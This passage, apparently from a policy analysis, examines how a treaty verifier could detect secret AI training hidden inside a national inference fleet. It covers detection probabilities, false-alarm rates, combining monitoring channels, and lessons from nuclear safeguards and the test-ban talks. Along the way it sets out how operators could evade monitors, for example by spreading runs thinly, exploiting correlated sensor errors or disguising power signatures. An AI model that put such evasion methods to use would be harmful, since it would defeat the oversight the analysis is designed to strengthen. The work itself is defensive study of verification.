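| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

Violating the MIRI draft would cost about as much as a few dozen chips and the equipment around them, while a 10²⁶ run would take about 75,000 H100s. With a normal data-centre network, 3,900 reference chips could do that run in the same 740 days. The 39 per cent in the last row does not reflect most of this difference. At 40 per cent utilisation, 75,000 H100s could do about 15 times as much 8-bit arithmetic in 740 days as the run uses, so they apparently spend most of the time waiting for data.

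A treaty would normally count the operations performed, however little the model learned from them. The run in the last row would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to produce a model that a well-planned run could match with 2.1 × 10²⁵. A thinly spread run would therefore break the rule well before its model reached the capability the rule was meant to prevent, which gives the verifier some extra time.

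In the simulator, the hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP costs $31 million at a network speed of 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. Rahman still rejects bandwidth caps as a countermeasure, mainly because nobody could audit every broadband customer. That objection is much weaker for a declared data centre, where inspectors can reach the cables. The cap of 1 MB a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed is 8 megabits, just below the slowest connection in the simulation. The simulated prices don't apply directly to a serving fleet, because each throttled group would hold far more than 16 chips, but the trend is encouraging.

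Rahman fitted the simulator's main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provided a check at an intermediate size, and in some respects performed better than the simulator's original settings predicted. Rahman considers the finding that such training can cross the proposed thresholds to be robust, but the exact figures to be very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The simulation also favors the operator by assuming an unlimited supply of good new text.

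The paper's claim that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins seems too strong. The cheapest 10²⁴ configuration passes its threshold by only about 30 per cent, apparently after the full 740 days, so it would need roughly three times the hardware to reach it in six months. At these prices, the extra hardware hardly changes the conclusion for the MIRI draft.

### Runs divided among cloud providers

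Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about detection. They study compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. Those companies would identify their customers, record basic measurements for every job and share reports with a regulator.

The provider compares each job's total operations, operations per second and network speed between machines with fixed thresholds. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only some of them counts as potentially training. The method then combines each customer's suspicious jobs, including consecutive jobs and simultaneous jobs that exchange data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, the regulator inspects. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP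 or more to avoid missing pieces of a larger run.

Their best argument is that disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the operations, speed and bandwidth that frontier training needs. They identify one exception, a run whose parts exchange almost no data, for example if developers could train a model's experts separately and combine them at the end. They considered this unproven at frontier scale, partly because the low-communication experiments they cite used models of at most 1 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has weakened that reason, although its contributors still had to exchange updates.

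The paper argues for its method without experiments or a false-alarm rate, and the method would struggle with a national service. The speed threshold would have to be about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 2.6 per cent of the reference fleet's output, to make a 10²⁶ run take at least three years. Lawful serving alone occupies 65 per cent of the chips in the example account, so the method would permanently label the account as potential training. Under a 10²⁴ limit, it would label even a service on a few dozen chips this way. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because only a handful of companies are involved, but here an inspection would still have to detect training hidden among permitted work. The method also relies on the cloud company to provide independent evidence about its customer, but the state may be both provider and customer.

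### How small chances add up

A thin run has to stay hidden for longer. If the verifier has a chance q of discovering it on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance of discovery within T days is

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

| Duration | Example from the reference fleet | If q is 0.1% | If q is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 1% share to 10²⁴ FLOP | 3% | 25% |
| 9.5 months | 10% share to 10²⁶ FLOP | 25% | 95% |
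| 19 months | 5% share to 10²⁶ FLOP | 44% | 99.7% |
| 8 years | 1% share to 10²⁶ FLOP | 94% | nearly 100% |

If each day brought an independent chance of detection, even weak monitoring would probably catch a frontier-scale run eventually. But a run to 10²⁴ FLOP can finish while the cumulative chance of detection is still low.

The table treats q as fixed, but q may depend on how thinly the run is spread. If chip-hours are sampled at random, q falls in exact proportion to the run's share of the fleet. Halving the share halves the daily chance of detection but doubles the number of days, so the operator gains nothing by spreading the run more thinly. Shavit proved similarly that, when inspectors use snapshots of chips' memory, an operator can't lower the chance of detection by dividing a run among more chips. With 299 random samples a month, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has about a 94 per cent chance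 of being sampled, whether it takes one month or ten.

Measurements that add up a noisy total are less reliable for detecting a thinly spread run. Suppose the daily chip account has a random error of 1 per cent of the fleet. Over T days, the hidden chip-hours grow in proportion to T, while the random error in the total grows only with √T. A run that uses 1 per cent of the fleet for 29 days adds up to about 5.4 times the typical error, which is hard to miss. At 0.1 per cent, the same amount of training takes 289 days and adds up to only 1.7 times the typical error, which could easily be chance.

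Spreading a run thinly may not protect it from whistleblowers, because an employee who knows about it can report it on any day, however few chips it uses. Rahman argues that whistleblower programmes particularly suit scattered training, because hundreds of sites need many staff. A small run inside one declared data centre needs fewer accomplices, so it is less exposed to whistleblowing than scattered training is. Rahman also rates whistleblowing as highly effective against private developers but weak against states.

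None of this accumulation helps with a blind spot that is the same every day. If an account overstates the chips needed for serving by 6 per cent because the benchmark was wrong, another year of accounts will contain the same mistake. If a share b of possible runs is permanently invisible to a method, the chance of detection becomes

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − q)ᵀ],

and never rises above 1 − b. In the facility-meter simulation, for instance, more time would leave detection of the strongest disguise near 87.5 per cent. The verifier has to change something to make further progress, such as the sensor, the benchmark or the choice of chips to inspect. Combining channels helps only if they miss different things. A power meter and a current probe could both overlook a run for the same reason, whereas a random re-execution probably wouldn't.

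### The missing test

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well any method detects a small share of training in a real serving fleet. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight GPUs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four, and name the lack of monitoring in a working data centre as a limitation. In the facility-meter simulation, the main run never fell below 20 per cent of the load. The daily chances in the table above are therefore illustrations, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

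A cooperative operator could supply the missing figure. It would run a known amount of training on 1 per cent of a live service during randomly chosen periods, and the verifier would try to identify those periods. The training could discard its updates, as in one of Kimpson's experiments, so that it produced no new model. If the verifier identified 59 out of 59 such runs, it could be 95 per cent confident of detecting more than 95 per cent of similar ones. If each run lasted a month, a single site would need almost five years to complete them, so several operators would have to share the work. Counting false alarms during the months without training would be just as useful.

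## False alarms in a national fleet, and how earlier treaties handled ambiguous evidence

A low rate of false alarms on one chip can still be unmanageable on 100,000. In Kimpson's test, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At the same rate, the reference fleet would raise

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400

false alarms an hour. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built on the chip's own counters wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of windows without training. If every chip in the fleet were serving, it would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. No inspectorate could investigate that many alarms one by one.

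### Why these figures are only an illustration

A single alarm is weak evidence of the true rate. If alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is consistent with between about 300 and 63,000 an hour across the fleet, at 95 per cent confidence. The alarm also came while the chip was idle. For serving, Kimpson's upper bound of 6.3 alarms an hour per chip would mean up to about 410,000 an hour across the 65,000 serving chips in the example account.

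The number of false alarms also depends on the alarm rule. Kimpson tried other thresholds and other rules for how many windows had to exceed them. Every version still detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, but some raised up to two alarms during the half-hour of serving and up to four while the chip was idle.

Better false-alarm figures would be fairly easy to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that 65,000 serving chips raise fewer than ten false alarms a day, a verifier needs about 467,000 chip-hours of serving without an alarm. The whole fleet would complete that in about seven hours, compared with 53 years for a single chip. The verifier would have to make sure that nobody trained models on the chips during that time.

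Multiplying one chip's false-alarm rate by 100,000 gives an average, but real alarms would probably come in bursts because the chips share software. A new version of the serving program could set off thousands of alarms in the same minute. Leaving idle time out of the reference, as Kimpson did in one test, would set off alarms on nearly all of the example fleet's 20,000 idle chips at once, though one explanation might clear them all.

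A verifier would also pool the readings from all the chips. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, about 1,990 of the 65,000 serving chips would be flagged at any moment. If their errors were independent, that number would typically vary by only about 44. Hidden training on 1,000 of the chips would add about 960 flags, far more than the normal variation. But new software that raised the false-alarm rate to 4.5 per cent would add about as many. Pooling can reveal a small hidden run only if the normal rate is stable, and nobody seems to have measured whether it is in a real national service.

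Rahman and Tajdari point out that a verifier can move the classifier's threshold without retraining it. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs. On a fleet this large, that would be workable only if a second check filtered the alarms.

### When two channels agree

Suppose a state declares that 65,000 chips are serving, but 650 of them, or 1 per cent, are secretly training. The counters flag 98.9 per cent of training and 3.06 per cent of other work. For the second channel, take a current probe with the rates from Kimpson's experiment: 99.9 per cent for training and 0.6 per cent for decode. If the two channels make their mistakes independently, the odds that a chip flagged by both is training are

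(650 / 64,350) × (98.9 / 3.06) × (99.9 / 0.6) ≈ 54 to 1.

The table compares this with two less favourable cases.

| Source of the alarm | Training chips flagged | Serving chips flagged | Chance that a flagged chip is training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters alone | 643 | 1,969 | 25% |
| Counters and probe, with independent errors | 642 | 12 | 98% |
| Counters and probe, if the probe repeats half of the counters' false alarms | 642 | 985 | 39% |

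The last row may be more accurate for these two instruments. Both respond to the chip's power draw, so a batch of long prompts that registers as training on one could easily register as training on the other. The probe is still a useful safeguard against forged counter readings, as Gargiulo and Kulp suggest. A verifier that needs independent errors should prefer a channel that measures something else, such as network traffic or the result of a re-run.

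Requiring both channels to agree also helps an operator who disguises training, because the operator then has to fool only one of them. At the laboratory detection rates for the hardest new disguise (42.6 per cent for the counters, 48 to 88 per cent for the probe), both channels would detect it 20 to 37 per cent of the time if their results were independent. A verifier could use agreement to decide which alarms to investigate first, while still following up a chip that only one channel keeps flagging.

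Even if the state is hiding nothing, about 12 chips will trigger both channels at any moment, and all of those alarms will be false.

The 54-to-1 odds are also for training of any kind, so if the state is allowed to fine-tune, agreement between the channels would barely change the odds of a violation.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards. Inspectors must investigate an anomaly, but it doesn't establish a violation. Nuclear inspectors and negotiators have dealt with this kind of ambiguity for decades.

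### Uranium for reactors and for weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors plants that are permitted to enrich uranium for power stations but could use the same centrifuges to enrich it for bombs, which is forbidden. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope U-235, most reactor fuel 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons material typically about 90 per cent.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), or 75 kg of U-235 in less enriched uranium. The glossary also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. It is 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium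 metal, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. The IAEA uses these times to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion.

A compute treaty could use its training limit as the significant quantity and the time needed to reach it as the conversion time. The whole reference fleet would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a tenth of it would take nine and a half months. Periodic inspections could work on that timescale. Under the MIRI draft's general ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the whole fleet would take seven hours and a tenth of it three days, both less than the shortest conversion time in the glossary. Monitoring would then have to be continuous and largely automatic.

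Nuclear inspectors also draw up a balance for each plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. If a large plant handles 1,000 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, an error of 0.2 per cent amounts to 80 kg of U-235, more than a significant quantity. The IAEA glossary lists hiding a diversion in the unaccounted-for material as one concealment method. It also describes protracted diversion, in which a state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. An operator might similarly spread a training run thinly over a fleet and hide it in unexplained chip-hours like those in the example account.

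When a seal breaks or a camera fails, the IAEA measures the material again to determine whether any has been taken, rather than assuming that it has. If necessary, it can isolate, or "freeze", unverified material until inspectors have measured it.

A verifier cannot re-measure last week's chip-hours. Uranium that nobody diverted is still in the plant, so inspectors can measure it again, but a chip normally keeps no trustworthy record of earlier work. The closest a verifier can come is to re-run a job from records the operator committed to at the time, which works only if those records exist and belong to that chip and hour.

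### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban negotiators of 1958 to 1963 had to distinguish underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that experts then accepted only one way to do so. The first wave from an explosion should push the ground upward at every distant station, while the first wave from an earthquake should pull it downward at some of them. The direction was often unclear when signals were weak.

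In 1958, experts from both sides recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations. The network's British designer expected it to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to explosions of 5 kilotons or more. The rest would need inspection. The Soviet estimate was about 20 a year, and the American estimate was 100. A few months later, the American seismologist Carl Romney estimated that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year resembled such explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

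Romney had very little seismic data. Only two of eight underground explosions in a recent American test series had produced enough to assess the network. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number for the Soviet Union and China was about zero. This is a good reason to distrust any fleet-wide alarm rate calculated from one alarm on one chip, though the laboratory figures could as easily be too low as too high.

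The usefulness of an inspection quota depended on the number of ambiguous events. If there had been almost none, three inspections would have been plenty. In February 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30 per cent of unidentified events, which its officials thought would deter cheating. They expected this to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which implies about 67 unidentified events there a year. Seven inspections chosen at random would have covered about 10 per cent of those events, and three would have covered 4.5 per cent.

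According to TIME's chronology, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, withdrew the offer in November 1961, and said in February 1963 that it might accept two or three. By then the Americans wanted seven. Kennedy administration officials disagreed among themselves about how many they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

To get around the impasse, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, proposed a five-year quota of 15 inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union and another 10 in the Kurile area alone. He noted in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could use at most four inspections from the general quota and three from the Kurile quota in one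 year. It would average five inspections a year but could make seven when it was especially suspicious.

The governments never agreed on how to resolve ambiguous cases. Instead, they left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for on-site inspections (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The nuclear powers then carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

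If an AI treaty exempted an ambiguous category of training, such as continued pretraining, developers could move their largest training runs into that category, as weapons designers moved their nuclear tests underground.

AI verification has an advantage over seismic monitoring. No government can reduce the number of earthquakes on its territory, but a state can make its permitted AI work easier to recognise by training on separate chips, declaring jobs in advance and keeping the records needed for re-runs. However, seismometers outside a country can record its explosions, while most of the AI measurements require access to the data centre.

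### Two missiles with the same first stage

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although their first stages were identical. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their radiation differed.

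The treaty limited missiles by range, which a neutron detector can't measure. The detector's reading instead reflected the number of warheads, which was a useful proxy because the Soviet Union couldn't easily change the reading without changing the missile. The power signature of training is less dependable because an operator can alter it with software.

According to Help Net Security, AI has no signal comparable to the neutron count, but this claim concerns how a military model will behave. The article describes monitoring compute as more promising, since compute leaves a measurable footprint. Laboratory results support this for distinguishing training from inference, but nobody has found such a signal for distinguishing forbidden training from permitted training. Unlike a missile, which stays the same between inspections, a chip can also switch jobs within seconds.

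Kimpson compares the reference recording of permitted work to a template in warhead verification, where inspectors check a warhead against one they believe to be genuine. The hard part is proving that the template is authentic. A state would create the same problem by secretly training a model while the verifier recorded the reference.

### How much certainty is enough

During the test-ban talks, Western governments wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted the number of inspections set on political grounds. Western governments also feared that a treaty without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of interviews with diplomats. Richards and Zavales argue that the governments were asking technical experts to settle a political question. Seismologists could estimate how many explosions a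 network would miss, but governments had to decide what number was acceptable.

The IAEA can set its detection target as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. For AI, the target might be a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days. The agreement should also specify how many false alarms both sides will tolerate, because a detector can reach almost any detection rate by flagging enough lawful work.

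An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that better monitoring may not make agreement easier. Its example is a treaty requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want chip inventories, network layouts, utilisation figures and details of the work. The same information could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

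If the parties withhold such details, more uncertainty remains, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand further monitoring. Better analysis doesn't remove the conflict, because software that helps find a hidden run could also reconstruct a laboratory's schedule from apparently harmless reports, including old ones the other side has stored.

False alarms make this worse, because investigating one means inspecting lawful work. If a detector kept 2,000 serving chips under suspicion, a verifier would always have an excuse to ask for more access.

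The article proposes a requirement called filterability, meaning that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A trusted cluster that reports only whether a re-run matched would be a step toward this. The author admits that nobody knows whether filterability can work against a hostile state. The article's example also involves a duty to declare runs, which the author calls a weaker bargain than a cap on capability. Under a ban, each side would probably want more certainty about the other, which would intensify the conflict.

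Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, even though they assume that distributed training works well, algorithms improve quickly and militaries use AI for secret work. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes requires special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly checked facility for confidential calculations. Because every tool is imperfect, they would combine several to cover one another's weaknesses.

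Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, start from the claims a verifier could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with authorities and industry, and they discuss how to develop verification tools that both sides trust. The test-ban talks set a precedent in 1960, when both sides agreed to joint seismic research. A shared trial on a live service could likewise give both countries the same false-alarm figures before they argue about how many false alarms are acceptable.

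### What to do about an unresolved alarm

| Response | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the operator | alarms with a simple cause, such as new software | the operator supplies the answers |
| Re-run on trusted chips | whether the declared job gives the recorded result | impossible without good records |
| Challenge inspection | which chips are present and how they are connected | slow, limited in number and revealing |
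| Temporary halt | nothing by itself, but it stops a possible run | interrupts lawful work |

Questioning the operator takes the least effort of any response, and it may be enough to resolve most alarms. Kimpson notes that an operator can depart from its declaration for legitimate reasons, such as an honest mistake or a necessary change of plan. An explanation is more convincing if it matches logs that the operator could not have edited after the alarm.

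The verifier can test the explanation by re-running the flagged work. Re-running everything that the counters flagged on 65,000 honest serving chips would occupy about 2,000 trusted chips. Re-running only the work that both channels flagged would occupy about 12, if the two channels' errors were independent.

Challenge inspections are too scarce to investigate routine alarms. If one alarm a day remained unresolved after questions and re-runs, seven inspections a year would cover only 2 per cent of them. Wiesner's regional quotas could help, since a state might accept frequent visits to buildings that only run public services but far fewer to sites it shares with the military. Unused visits could carry over to later years. The agreement would also have to say who can order a visit, since the 1958 Soviet proposal would have let any member of the control commission veto one.

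The IAEA's practice of isolating unverified material is a good model for a temporary halt, because it needn't affect the whole plant. Pausing 12 chips would hardly affect a national service, and pausing 2,000 would remove about 3 per cent of its serving capacity. Pausing the whole fleet, as the MIRI draft could require, would cut the population off from the service because of an alarm that is probably false. Cutting the power erases a chip's working memory, so the verifier should first save a copy or a cryptographic fingerprint of that memory.

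The agreement's compute limit determines how much time the verifier has for these steps. If a hidden run uses a tenth of the reference fleet, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves months for questions, re-runs and a visit before anyone considers a halt. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier has only days and might have to pause the suspect chips before asking questions.
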